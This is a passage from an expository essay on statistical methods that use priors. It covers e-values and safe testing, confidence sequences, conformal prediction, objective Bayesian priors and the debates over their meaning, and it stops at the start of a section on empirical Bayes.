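A test can use a prior in a similar way. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) bases its theory on the e-value, a statistic that is never negative and has an expectation of at most 1 if the null hypothesis, say θ = 0, is true. The paper compares the e-value to a ticket that costs $1 and pays out the e-value in dollars. Buyers can't expect a profit if the null hypothesis is true, so a large payout is evidence against the null hypothesis.

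An e-value is nonnegative and has an expectation of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 if the null is true. A test that rejects at 20 or more therefore has a Type I error rate of at most 5%.

To construct an e-value, choose any probability distribution w over θ before seeing the data, and use it to average the likelihood ratio:

$$E(y) = \int \frac{p(y \mid \theta)}{p(y \mid 0)}\; w(\theta)\, d\theta$$

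Under the null hypothesis y has density p(y | 0), which cancels the denominator. The expectation is

$$\int p(y \mid 0)\, E(y)\, dy = \int w(\theta) \left( \int p(y \mid \theta)\, dy \right) d\theta = \int w(\theta)\, d\theta = 1$$

The inner integral is 1 because p(y | θ) is a probability density. The proof uses only two properties of w, that its total mass is 1 and that it doesn't depend on y.

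With a standard normal w, the e-value for a single measurement is

$$E(y) = \frac{e^{y^2/4}}{\sqrt 2}$$

and for y = 1.5 it is about 1.24. Bayesians know the same number as a Bayes factor, the factor by which the data multiply the odds of one hypothesis against another. Here the alternative to the null hypothesis is that θ comes from w. Someone who started with even odds would now give the null hypothesis a probability of 45%. To accept that figure one has to accept both w and the even odds, whereas the bound on the Type I error rate needs neither.

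If the analyst had instead chosen a w centered at 5, still with variance 1, the e-value would be only 0.10, but its expectation under the null hypothesis would still be 1. So a poor choice of w makes a real effect harder to detect but doesn't increase the risk of a false alarm. The best w in hindsight puts all its mass on 1.5 and gives an e-value of 3.08. An analyst who chose w this way after seeing each measurement would report $e^{y^2/2}$, whose expectation under the null hypothesis is infinite.

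The guarantee requires a more extreme measurement. With the standard normal w, the e-value reaches 20 only if the measurement is at least 3.66 away from zero, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary test.

It also matters that this null hypothesis names a single value. If it allows several, a Bayes factor needs a second prior over those values, and in general its expectation is 1 only on average over that prior and may be higher for some of the values. Grünwald and colleagues prove that for any prior on the alternative, there is a matching way to average over the null hypothesis that gives an e-value. An analyst who wants this guarantee can therefore choose the prior on the alternative freely, but not the one on the null. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, likewise limits error control for Bayes factors to null hypotheses with a single value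 and to certain others with special priors.

### Ville's inequality and early stopping

The main attraction of e-values is that they let researchers look at the data as they arrive. After n measurements with sum S, the e-value with a standard normal w is

$$E_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{S^2}{2(n+1)}\right)$$

If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of $E_{n+1}$, given the measurements so far, is $E_n$. A process with this property is a martingale, and it behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. In 1939 Jean Ville proved that for any nonnegative martingale that starts at 1,

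$$\Pr(E_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha$$

The proof uses the fact that choosing when to quit can't make a fair game profitable. A gambler who starts with $1 and quits on reaching $20 finishes with at most $1 on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1/20.

Researchers can therefore compute the e-value after every measurement, stop as soon as it reaches 20, or collect more data because the result looks promising. They need not plan a sample size, and their Type I error rate is still at most 5%. An ordinary 5% test doesn't allow this. With five equally spaced looks at the data, the chance of a false rejection at one of them is about 14%, and with unlimited looks a false rejection is certain to come eventually. (Whether the reason for stopping should affect the evidence at all is a separate dispute about likelihood.)

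Companies often monitor online experiments continuously. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes a rule for stopping such experiments when the Bayes factor reaches 1/α. The rule needs a proper prior because a flat prior leaves the Bayes factor undefined.

Ville's inequality also gives confidence sequences, which are confidence intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously. To get one, the analyst tests every candidate value of θ with an e-value and keeps those whose e-value has stayed below 20. *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023) gives the formula for a normal w centered on the candidate under test. This method goes back to Herbert Robbins in the late 1960s. If w has variance 1, a hundred measurements averaging 1.5 give the interval (1.17, 1.83). The ordinary interval is narrower, (1.30, 1.70), but it holds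 only if the analyst fixed the sample size beforehand.

In *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020) apply this to a harder problem, in which the unknown is a whole function. Bayesians often put a prior on its shape, but it is hard to know in advance how smooth the function is. In one simulation, they drew a function from one prior and analyzed it with another. The Bayesian bands were narrow and wrong after three observations and still wrong after sixty. Neiswanger and Ramdas's own bands used the same wrong prior and were very wide at first, but narrowed as data came in. If the prior is right, the Bayesian bands are narrower than theirs. Their guarantee still assumes a correct model for the noise in the observations, and the user has to limit the class of functions in some way.

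The ordinary test rejects θ = 0 after 100 measurements if their average is at least 0.20 from zero. A test that allows early stopping requires a larger distance, and how much larger depends on w. With the standard normal w, the average must be at least 0.33 from zero. If the researchers plan for exactly 100 measurements, they can lower this to about 0.27 with a method that Grünwald and colleagues describe, which puts half of w's mass on each of two points, here −0.27 and 0.27. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the threshold of 20 is higher than necessary if sampling has to end by a known date, so part of the extra distance is avoidable.

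### Mixtures of forecasters

In prediction with expert advice, the guarantee holds even without a probability model for the data. If 1,000 forecasters each announce a probability of rain every day, someone can do nearly as well as the best of them, without knowing in advance who that will be, by mixing their forecasts as a Bayesian would.

The person gives forecaster $i$ a starting weight $w_i$, with the weights summing to one. After each day, they multiply each weight by the probability its forecaster gave to what happened, then rescale the weights to sum to one again. This is Bayes' theorem with the forecasters as hypotheses. The person's forecast is the weighted average of the day's forecasts.

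The score for each day is the log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. Let $p_i(x)$ be the product of the probabilities that forecaster i gave to the sequence of outcomes x, and $p_{mix}(x)$ the same product for the mixture. The updating rule makes $p_{mix}(x)$ equal to $\sum_j w_j\, p_j(x)$. No term in this sum is negative, so it is at least as large as any one of its terms:

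$$-\ln p_{mix}(x) \;\le\; -\ln\big(w_i\, p_i(x)\big) \;=\; -\ln p_i(x) + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}$$

The mixture's total loss is therefore never more than ln(1/$w_i$) above the total loss of forecaster i. With equal weights on 1,000 forecasters, this bound is 6.9. It covers the whole sequence, so over 10,000 days it averages less than 0.001 a day. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives this short proof, which holds for every sequence, even one an opponent chose to make the mixture predict badly.

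Someone who trusts a particular forecaster can give it half the weight and split the rest equally among the others. The bound then falls to 0.7 relative to the favorite and rises to 7.6 relative to each of the others, so misplaced trust does little harm. But the guarantee is only relative to the forecasters, and if all of them are terrible, the mixture may be terrible too.

The guarantee also depends on the loss used to score the forecasts. According to *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014), a regret bound that doesn't grow with the number of rounds is possible only for losses with a property called mixability, which the log loss has.

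The same inequality applies to e-values. If w spreads its mass equally over 1,000 values of θ, the e-value is at least a thousandth of the largest likelihood ratio among them. When the data strongly favor one of these values, that ratio grows exponentially with the sample size, so the factor of 1,000 soon matters little.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives almost any forecasting method a coverage guarantee. Suppose a hospital has a Bayesian model that predicts how long patients will stay, and wants an interval for the next patient. In the most common version, the hospital fits the model to some old data, then scores each of 99 other patients, whose stays it knows, by how badly the model's prediction missed. The score could be minus the probability density the model gave to the actual stay. The prediction set for the new patient contains every length of stay whose score would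 be no higher than the 95th smallest of the 99 scores.

If the 100 patients are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, and no scores are tied, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is therefore among the 95 lowest with probability 95%, and in that case the set contains the true length of stay.

The prior and the likelihood in the hospital's model affect only the scores. A good model usually gives small sets, and an absurd one may give sets too large to be useful, but the sets have 95% coverage either way. Pratt's intervals and e-values need a correct probability model for the data, at least under the hypothesis being tested, but conformal prediction doesn't. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests using conformal prediction to correct Bayesian predictions that have serious frequentist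 problems. The coverage still depends on exchangeability, which can also fail, for instance if the hospital starts to admit sicker patients.

The 95% is also an average over the sets of 99 patients that the hospital might have used. Given the 99 it did use, coverage for future patients may be higher or lower. If the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, coverage is below 95% for about 44% of such sets.

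Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, argue that a Bayesian approach handles this better. They consider priors over the unknown distribution of future losses and, rather than choosing one, take the worst case over all priors consistent with the calibration data (the 99 patients in the example). This gives an upper bound on the expected loss. The bound is itself uncertain because nobody knows exactly where the observed losses fall in the distribution. Requiring only the average of this bound to meet the target gives the usual conformal rule. Snell and Griffiths instead require the bound to meet the target with 95% probability.

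They tested this on a task in which a program lists the objects in a photograph and may miss only a limited share of them. Across 10,000 random splits of the data, an extension of conformal prediction to losses of this kind exceeded the limit in 44% of splits. Their method exceeded it in 5%, and its lists were only slightly longer, averaging 3.04 objects instead of 2.93.

Snell and Griffiths see this as exposing a shortcoming of frequentist guarantees. But they also tested a frequentist method that aims to meet the limit for most calibration sets. It never exceeded the limit, though its lists were longer still, at 3.57. The important difference is therefore between a guarantee that averages over calibration sets and one that holds for most of them, and frequentists can offer either. The Bayesian method provided the stronger guarantee with shorter lists than this frequentist method, without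 choosing a prior.

### Whether w is really a prior

In Pratt's intervals and in most of the e-values above, w meets the usual definition of a prior, but some researchers qualify the word. Neiswanger and Ramdas distinguish a "working prior" from one that they assume to be correct. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* puts "prior" in quotation marks when it refers to the experts' starting weights. In *The E-Posterior*, Grünwald (2023) writes that a Bayesian has to believe the prior to trust the conclusion, whereas a user of his method has a guarantee and hopes to be lucky. The bounds are tight if the prior suits the data and "loose rather than wrong" if it doesn't.

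The qualification is justified because some of these distributions could hardly be anyone's beliefs. The confidence sequence above uses a different w for each candidate value, centered on that value, and nobody can expect θ to be near both 1.2 and 1.8. The two-point w changes with the planned sample size, as the prior behind the minimax estimate did. Evans, Hansen and Stark studied a mean known to lie within certain bounds around zero. When the bounds are narrow, the interval with the smallest worst-case average width is a truncated version of the one that Pratt's method gives for a prior with all its mass on zero. A statistician can use that interval to minimize that width without thinking that the mean is zero. And perhaps none of the forecasters is right, so there may be no true hypothesis for the weights to be about.

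However, belief still matters for some claims about these methods. Pratt's interval has 95% coverage whatever anyone believes, but the 12% reduction in width is an average over the prior. That reduction is a reason to use the interval only for someone who thinks θ is probably near zero. So w is a prior in the full sense when it is used to justify choosing the method.

This also means that two frequentists can analyze the same measurement with the same model and get different 95% intervals, because they expected different things. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, concede that the size of an e-value similarly depends on how the analyst chose to bet. They reply that there are often several possible P-values for a problem too. An analyst who can't decide between several distributions can average the resulting e-values, using weights fixed in advance, and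 the average is also an e-value. Reporting only the largest of several e-values would lose the guarantee.

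## Priors chosen by a formal rule

An analyst who picks a distribution w for an e-value need not believe it. Objective Bayesians also use priors that express nobody's belief, but they apply Bayes' theorem and report the posterior as their conclusion. They derive their priors by a formal rule, usually from the statistical model alone. Two people who use the same rule, model and data therefore get the same posterior, whatever they believed beforehand.

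### Flat priors

The oldest rule is to make the prior flat. Thomas Bayes did this for the unknown probability p of success in a series of n trials, in a paper published posthumously in 1763. According to Berger, Bernardo and Sun in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, he chose a flat prior because it makes every number of successes from 0 to n equally probable before the trials begin. Pierre-Simon Laplace extended flat priors to all unknown parameters, though he argued that one should first describe the problem using parameters whose values are equally likely. This approach, known as "inverse probability", was arguably the main method of formal statistical inference until the 1920s.

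If 10 trials produce no successes, the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), gives a Beta(1, 11) posterior with mean 1/12, or 0.083.

The trouble is that a prior can't be flat in every description of the problem. Someone might care about p², the probability that two trials in a row both succeed, and put a flat prior on that instead. This gives p the density 2p. The prior probability that p is below ½ falls from 50% to 25%, and the posterior mean rises to 0.154. The table gives results for four choices:

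| Flat prior on | Density for p, up to a constant | Posterior mean of p | 95% upper limit for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| p² | p | 0.154 | 0.34 |
| p | 1 | 0.083 | 0.24 |
| arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 0.045 | 0.17 |
| log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) | 1/(p(1 − p)) | none | none |

All four analysts could say they had assumed nothing. The differences shrink with more data. Berger and colleagues calculate that after 5 successes in 30 trials, the prior flat on p gives an estimate of 0.188 and the prior flat on arcsin √p gives 0.177.

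### Jeffreys' prior

In the 1930s Harold Jeffreys looked for a rule that would give the same answer in every parameterisation. He based it on the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves on average, and so how well the data can distinguish neighboring values of θ:

$$I(\theta) = E\left[-\frac{d^2}{d\theta^2} \ln p(y \mid \theta)\right], \qquad \pi(\theta) \propto \sqrt{I(\theta)}$$

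If φ is another way to express θ, the information about φ is $I(\theta)\,(d\theta/d\phi)^2$. Its square root is $\sqrt{I(\theta)}\,|d\theta/d\phi|$, and $|d\theta/d\phi|$ is the factor that converts a density for θ into a density for φ. The rule therefore gives the same prior whether it is applied to θ or to φ.

For x successes in n trials, the log-likelihood is x ln p + (n − x) ln(1 − p), up to a constant. Differentiating twice and replacing x by its expected value np gives

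$$I(p) = \frac{n}{p} + \frac{n}{1-p} = \frac{n}{p(1-p)}$$

Jeffreys' prior is therefore proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). This is Beta(½, ½), the prior in the third row of the table. After no successes in 10 trials, it gives a posterior mean of 0.5/11, or about 0.045. For a normal mean with known variance, the information is the same for every θ, so Jeffreys' prior is flat and the measurement of 1.5 again gives the interval (−0.46, 3.46).

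The expectation in the formula runs over data that the experiment might have produced, so the prior depends on the design. Suppose the experimenter continues until a fixed number r of successes. The number of trials N is now random with mean r/p, and the information becomes

$$I(p) = \frac{r}{p^2} + \frac{r/p - r}{(1-p)^2} = \frac{r}{p^2(1-p)}$$

When an experimenter runs trials until the first success, Jeffreys' rule gives the success probability p a prior proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)), which is improper. If the first success comes on the tenth trial, the posterior mean of p is 0.095. If the experimenter had instead planned 10 trials and seen one success, the rule would have given a different prior and a posterior mean of 0.136. The two likelihoods are proportional, so Jeffreys' rule violates the likelihood principle, under which the two results carry the same evidence about p.

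Berger (2006) defends priors of this kind in *The case for objective Bayesian analysis*. He accepts such violations as "the price that has to be paid for objectivity" and considers them extremely minor in practice. With 10 successes in 100 trials, the two posterior means are indeed close, at 0.100 and 0.104.

The rule does worse with several unknown parameters. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, it gives intervals for the mean that are too short. With five observations, the 95% intervals contain the true mean only 92% of the time. Jeffreys disliked this result and recommended a different prior from the one his rule gives.

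Berger and colleagues give a more striking example. Suppose there are 1,000 categories with unknown probabilities and only three observations, two in one category and one in another. Jeffreys' prior in effect adds half an observation to every category. The 998 empty categories gain 499 imaginary observations, and the two that contain all the data have a combined posterior probability of 0.8%. Berger and colleagues say they know of no problem with several parameters in which anyone has verified that Jeffreys' rule is satisfactory.

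### Reference priors and maximum entropy

José Bernardo proposed a different aim in 1979, which he and Berger later developed: choose the prior that leaves the data as much as possible to add. The measure of what the data add is the average divergence between posterior and prior,

$$\iint p(y \mid \theta)\, \pi(\theta)\, \ln\frac{\pi(\theta \mid y)}{\pi(\theta)}\; d\theta\, dy$$

If the prior puts all its mass on one point, the expected information gain is zero, because no data can change that prior. Maximising the expected gain for the actual sample size typically gives a prior concentrated on a few separate points, which change with the sample size. Bernardo therefore imagined repeating the whole experiment k times and obtained the reference prior by taking the limit as k grows.

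For a well-behaved model with one parameter, the reference prior is Jeffreys' prior, but the method also works where Fisher information is undefined. For example, let y be one draw from a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown θ. The reference prior is 1/θ, and the posterior gives a 95% probability that θ lies between y and 20y. This interval also has exactly 95% coverage, because it misses θ only when y is below θ/20, which has probability 5%.

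When a model has several parameters, the analyst has to name the one of interest. The analyst first finds a prior for the other parameters given that one, then averages them out and applies the rule again. The reference prior therefore depends on which parameter is of interest, and Berger notes that a normal model has one for the mean μ and another for μ/σ.

This can lead to conflicting answers. In the example with 1,000 categories, the reference prior for any one category gives that category a posterior mean of (x + ½)/4, where x is its count. Each empty category gets 0.125, and the thousand posterior means add up to almost 126, though the probabilities must add up to 1. When all the categories matter at once, Berger and colleagues recommend a compromise prior that adds a thousandth of an observation to each category. The two categories with data then have posterior means of about 0.50 and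 0.25.

Maximum entropy, a rule associated with the physicist Edwin Jaynes, selects the distribution with the largest entropy among those that fit the facts the analyst knows. The entropy of a distribution with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_k$ is $-\sum q_i \ln q_i$, which is largest when the probabilities are all equal. If the analyst knows only that a die's average roll is 4.5, the rule gives probabilities of the form $q_i \propto e^{\lambda i}$, which rise from 5% for a one to 35% for a six. For a quantity that can take any real value, with known mean 0 and variance 1, the rule gives the standard normal prior from the first section.

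Maximum entropy priors carry the information in their constraints, so they are more informative than the other priors chosen by a formal rule. If there are no constraints, the rule gives a uniform prior for a parameter p between 0 and 1. But the entropy of a continuous distribution depends on the parameterisation, so applying the rule to p² would make the prior uniform in p² instead.

### Priors that match confidence intervals

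Another approach is to judge a prior by the coverage of its posterior intervals. A one-sided interval contains everything below a chosen quantile of the posterior. For almost any prior, the difference between the interval's coverage and its stated probability shrinks like 1/√n as the sample size n grows. In 1963 Welch and Peers showed that in a regular model with one parameter, only Jeffreys' prior makes this difference shrink like 1/n.

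The prior can matter a great deal in a small sample, such as a single waiting time y from an exponential distribution with mean θ. Under Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to 1/θ, the posterior probability that θ is below t is $e^{-y/t}$. The 95% posterior interval therefore runs from 0 to 19.5y, and it has exactly 95% coverage. Under a flat prior on the rate 1/θ, the 95% posterior interval runs from 0 to 2.8y and covers the true mean only 70% of the time.

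When a model has several parameters, there may be many matching priors for one parameter and none that works for all of them. But if the model keeps its form under changes such as a new unit of measurement, the right-Haar prior, which comes from group theory, gives exact coverage.

Berger uses a medical problem to show the practical value of such results. Mossman, a psychiatrist, wanted a confidence interval for the chance that someone with a positive test is ill. The screening example took the disease's frequency and the test's two error rates as known, but Mossman had only sample estimates of all three. Berger told him to give each quantity a Jeffreys prior, draw 10,000 sets of values from the posteriors, calculate the chance of illness for each set, and keep the middle 95% of the results.

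In simulations with samples of 20, Berger's intervals missed the true value 5.6%, 4.7% and 5.2% of the time in three settings. A standard method based on log-odds missed it 3.1%, 0.2% and 4.4% of the time. Two other classical methods came slightly closer to the 5% target than Berger's in the first setting but were further from it in the other two. Berger's intervals were also shorter on average. Mossman could run the method in a spreadsheet.

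### Improper posteriors

Many of these priors are improper, so Bayes' theorem strictly doesn't apply to them. Berger and colleagues justify their use with a limiting argument. An analyst can make an improper prior proper by restricting it to a bounded region, and then enlarge the region. If the formula for the posterior has a finite total under the improper prior, the posteriors from the restricted priors converge to the posterior it gives, in a sense that Berger and colleagues define.

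The total is not always finite. If 10 trials produce no successes, the prior that is flat on the log-odds gives a posterior proportional to $(1-p)^9/p$. Its integral near p = 0 is infinite, which is why the last row of the table is empty. Bounding the log-odds makes the integral finite, but the posterior mean then depends on an arbitrary choice of bounds. It is 0.014 with bounds at −10 and 10, and 0.001 with bounds at −100 and 100.

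Statisticians often run into improper posteriors when they estimate how much a group of means vary. Suppose the means come from a normal distribution with unknown variance τ², and each is measured once, with error variance 1. If the prior is proportional to 1/τ², the usual choice for the variance of measurements, it has infinite mass near τ² = 0. The data can never rule out τ² = 0, because noise alone could explain any differences between the measurements. The posterior therefore also has infinite mass near zero, which makes it improper.

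Many analysts replace 1/τ² with a proper prior that is very close to it. The posterior is then proper, but it concentrates near zero nearly regardless of the data. Berger considers this worse than using 1/τ² itself, because that failure would at least have been visible. He recommends 1/τ instead. He also warns that simulation methods may return numbers even when the posterior is improper, which can make the problem hard to notice.

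### The marginalization paradox

Some improper priors cause trouble even when the posterior is proper. Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek published a series of examples of this in 1973. *The marginalization paradox and the formal Bayes' law* (2007) describes such problems as ordinary and not contrived.

In an example from Stone and Dawid, which *Improper posteriors are not improper* (2017) sets out, X and Y are independent exponential waiting times with rates θφ and φ. Only θ, the ratio of the rates, is of interest. The ratio of the times, Z = Y/X, has a density that doesn't depend on φ:

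$$f(z \mid \theta) = \frac{\theta}{(\theta+z)^2}$$

An analyst who sees only z, and has a proper prior π(θ), gets a posterior proportional to θπ(θ)/(θ + z)². A second analyst sees both times, uses the same π(θ), and adds a flat prior for φ. Integrating φ out gives

$$\pi(\theta)\int_0^\infty \theta \phi^2 e^{-\phi(\theta x + y)}\, d\phi \;\propto\; \frac{\theta\,\pi(\theta)}{(\theta+z)^3}$$

This posterior also depends on the data only through z, but the power in the denominator is different. Suppose θ is either 1 or 4, with equal prior probabilities, and the two waiting times are equal, so z = 1. The first analyst gives θ = 1 a probability of 61%, and the second gives it 80%. They share a prior for θ and both use the data only through z, so they ought to agree, and with proper priors they would have to.

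Lindqvist and Taraldsen (2017), in *On the proper treatment of improper distributions*, locate the error in treating a posterior given x and z as the posterior given z alone when it doesn't depend on x. This step is valid for proper distributions, but improper ones must meet a further condition. That condition fails here because the flat prior for φ gives infinite mass to every range of values of Z. *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) accordingly treats the paradox as an argument against calculating with improper distributions as if they obeyed all the rules for proper ones.

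That explains the contradiction, but an analyst still has to choose a prior for φ. In this example, a density proportional to 1/φ, which is also improper, makes the two analysts agree. Berger describes a harder case, the correlation between two normal variables. A right-Haar prior gives intervals for the correlation with exact coverage but produces the paradox, while a reference prior avoids it. Exact coverage and freedom from the paradox are therefore separate requirements.

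### Stein's example with 100 means

In 1959 Charles Stein gave an example in which flat priors give very poor results, though not because they are improper. The example can be set up with 100 unknown means θᵢ and one measurement yᵢ of each, with variance 1. As with the single measurement, a flat prior makes each posterior normal with mean yᵢ and variance 1, and the 95% interval for each mean separately has 95% coverage.

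Now suppose that the quantity of interest is the sum of the squared means, and that its true value is 100. Noise adds about 1 to each squared measurement, so the sum of the yᵢ² is typically near 200. A good estimate would subtract 100 to correct for this. The posterior mean instead adds another 100:

$$E\Big[\sum \theta_i^2 \,\Big|\, y\Big] = \sum \left(y_i^2 + 1\right) \approx 300$$

The posterior variance is $2(100 + 2\sum y_i^2)$, or about 1,000, so the standard deviation is about 32. The true value of 100 is more than six standard deviations below the posterior mean.

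The flat prior puts nearly all its mass on enormous values of the sum of the squared means, because doubling the radius of a ball in 100 dimensions multiplies its volume by 2¹⁰⁰. A proper prior that is almost flat has the same effect. If each mean has a normal prior with variance 10,000, the expected sum of squares is a million, and the posterior is practically the same as under the flat prior.

The reference prior for this question divides the flat density by the 99th power of the distance from the origin. This cancels the growth in volume, gives every distance equal weight, and puts the posterior for the sum close to 100. Objective Bayesians can therefore solve Stein's problem, but only if they know in advance that the sum is the quantity of interest.

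### Berger and Goldstein on objectivity

The journal *Bayesian Analysis* published Berger's defense together with Goldstein's *Subjective Bayesian Analysis* (2006), which argues that only the subjective approach can handle many important practical problems. Berger uses both approaches, and much of his argument concerns what experts have time to do. In a fuel economy study with about 3,000 parameters, his team asked engineers for priors on some of them. This was expensive, and different engineers' priors almost never overlapped. In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Berger says that in his work on computer models, about 15 unknowns needed objective treatment for every one that received a subjective prior.

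Goldstein (2006), in *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics*, accepts priors chosen by a formal rule as shortcuts but prefers to call the approach "formal Bayes" rather than "objective Bayes". He considers a judgment objective if any rational person would have to reach it from the evidence. He doesn't mind calling a result objective when the data are strong enough to overwhelm every reasonable prior. Otherwise, he argues, a default prior has no special status, and the word "objective" will mislead scientists.

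Berger had defended the name "objective" partly because he thought no alternative would carry the same weight outside statistics. Goldstein answers that a money-back guarantee would carry weight too, but only honest statisticians with money to refund should offer one. He is right about the name, because formal rules can disagree and the data don't determine which one to use. After 10 failures in 10 trials, the posterior mean for p was 0.045 under one rule and 0.083 under another. Berger and colleagues later concede that "there is no unambiguous objectivity" and propose that statisticians agree on conventional priors that represent minimal information in some sense and perform well.

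Goldstein and Berger disagree less about practice than it may seem. Goldstein imagines a drug that passes a standard test although very similar drugs have proved dangerous, and doubts that a regulator would want to ignore the earlier evidence. Berger's position doesn't require ignoring it, since he says scientists gladly build accepted knowledge into an analysis and want objective treatment for the parts where there is no knowledge or agreement.

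Other commentators were harsher. O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, called objective Bayes a "dangerous heresy", though he admitted that his language was deliberately dramatic. Berger replied that people who call themselves subjectivists often use vague priors that specialists know to be terrible. A post on Andrew Gelman's blog, also called *The case for objective Bayesian analysis* (2006), took a middle position, favoring vague but proper priors combined with model checks. The τ² example shows that a prior being proper isn't enough, though a model check might catch the mistake.

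Subjectivists also complain that objective priors are incoherent. After one measurement y of a normal mean θ, with standard deviation 1, the flat prior gives a probability of ½ that θ is below y, whatever y is. Someone who offers even odds on this loses on average to an opponent who bets that θ is below y only when y is positive. The opponent wins every bet if θ is zero or negative, 59% of them if θ is 1, and more than half whatever θ is.

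Berger replies that almost any objective method, Bayesian or not, would also give a probability of ½, so a report on what the data show should not have to be immune to such bets. He adds that real subjective analyses are incoherent too. An expert with three hours to describe five parameters will almost certainly give one of them a different prior than if all three hours had gone to that one. This is a fair point about practice, but the expert's inconsistency is a measurement error that more time could reduce, whereas the even-odds bets would lose money however carefully the analyst applied the rule.

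### Fraser's charge of "quick and dirty confidence"

The statistician Donald Fraser criticised objective priors from the frequentist side. In *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?* (2011), he points out that Bayes' theorem derives the posterior from two distributions, one of which is the prior. If no real prior exists and the analyst makes one up, the theorem doesn't turn the result into a real probability. In his view, posteriors from flat priors are well regarded because they happen to agree with confidence intervals when the data equal θ plus noise of a fixed shape. In other problems, he argues, they are only an approximation that is easy to compute but sometimes badly wrong.

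One of his examples comes from particle physics, where a known background sets a lower limit on a signal. Let θ be a normal mean that can't be negative, with a flat prior on the values from zero up. After a measurement of 1.5, the posterior probability that θ is above 0.29 is 95%. If θ is in fact zero, a 95% lower bound computed this way is wrong every time, because the posterior puts all its probability above zero. The ordinary lower confidence bound for this measurement is −0.14, which means the data don't rule out zero.

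Robert (2011), in *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"*, answers that Bayesian intervals were never meant to guarantee coverage. They describe θ given the measurement that occurred, and he sees no reason to judge them by measurements that didn't occur. He calls the prior a "reference measure" that probability statements require, so in his view it needn't describe how θ arose. Fraser replies in his *Rejoinder* (2011) that adding something arbitrary makes the result arbitrary, and that anyone who states a probability should expect others to check it by simulation. Wasserman (2011), in *Frasian Inference*, sides with Fraser and adds cases with infinitely many parameters. In one, a common Bayesian method for estimating a whole distribution generally has zero worst-case coverage.

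Robert's answer works for someone who believes the prior, since 95% posterior statements are true 95% of the time when averaged over that prior. But no sequence of true values could follow a flat distribution over an infinite line, and people who use objective priors don't claim to believe them, so they need another account of what the 95% means.

### What the posterior means if nobody believes the prior

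In *Who is Really Doing the Work?* (2011), the philosopher Deborah Mayo asks what a posterior means when it comes from a conventional prior, since such priors are not supposed to express uncertainty, ignorance or degrees of belief. She also asks why anyone needs a prior whose purpose is to have as little influence as possible. She quotes earlier work in which she and David Cox argue that agreement with confidence intervals doesn't vindicate these priors. If the intervals' coverage is the reason to trust the priors, frequentist theory provides the justification.

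One answer to her second question is that a prior lets the analyst use Bayes' theorem, which accounts for how informative the data turned out to be. Berger and colleagues illustrate this with two observations, each equal to θ + 1 or θ − 1 with probability ½. If the observations differ, their average is exactly θ. If they are the same, subtracting 1 gives θ half the time. This procedure is right in 75% of samples, but that figure describes neither case well. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the estimate is correct is 100% when the observations differ and 50% when they are the same. A frequentist can get the same figures by calculating coverage separately for the two cases, but in complicated problems it is hard to know which cases to separate.

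Berger's *Rejoinder* comes closest to answering Mayo's first question, though it appeared five years before her post. Berger says that an objective posterior conveys what one can learn from the data "under an assumption of minimal prior information". For one measurement of a normal mean, he would be very comfortable with the flat-prior answer, even though many reasonable priors would give a different one.

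On this reading, 95% is the probability that someone who started from the flat prior should give to θ lying in the interval (−0.46, 3.46). Readers who know more can start from a different prior. This meaning is clear but weaker than "θ has a 95% probability of lying here", and it depends on a definition of minimal information that changes with the rule, the design and the parameter of interest.

Mayo's point about matching is harder to answer, and some Bayesians accept it. Wasserman (2006), in *Frequentist Bayes is objective*, holds that Bayesian procedures are objective when they have good frequentist properties. Berger doesn't fully agree, because in some problems any method that guarantees 95% coverage must sometimes give the entire real line as its interval, and it would be silly to report 95% confidence in an interval that is certain to contain θ. He wants coverage when it is compatible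 with a sensible answer for the data at hand.

### Which parts of the claim these priors trouble

The claim that every Bayesian method needs a prior still holds, but it doesn't imply, as people usually assume, that a Bayesian must bring in information from outside the data and the model. Jeffreys' rule and the reference method use only the model and the question, so the analyst adds only a choice of rule. Strictly defining a prior as a probability distribution would also exclude the flat prior on the real line, and with it one of the most common Bayesian analyses.

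The claim that every method belongs to one school is harder to defend. For a waiting time y, the interval for θ from 0 to 19.5y is both a 95% credible interval under Jeffreys' prior and a 95% confidence interval. Mossman asked for a confidence interval, and the best way Berger found to get one was to compute a posterior. The school each calculation belongs to depends on whether the user goes on to assert a probability for θ or a success rate for the procedure, not on the calculation itself.

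The claim that no frequentist method uses a prior had already failed, and matching priors give frequentist methods another way to use one. They do not affect the fourth claim, that every problem supplies either a prior or none. A tester who knows only that fewer than one student in ten has the talent could use a flat prior between 0 and 0.1, but the flatness would come from the rule, not from anything the tester knows.

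## Empirical Bayes, where the prior is estimated from the data

Robbins, in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), complained that arbitrary rules such as Jeffreys' don't help an experimenter who doesn't know the real prior. He saw a way to learn the real prior when the same kind of problem comes up many times, and called it empirical Bayes. A car insurer, for example, has thousands of customers, each with an unknown accident rate. If those rates are draws from a single distribution, that distribution is the right prior for every customer, and the insurer can learn about it from everyone's claims.

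### Robbins's formula for counts

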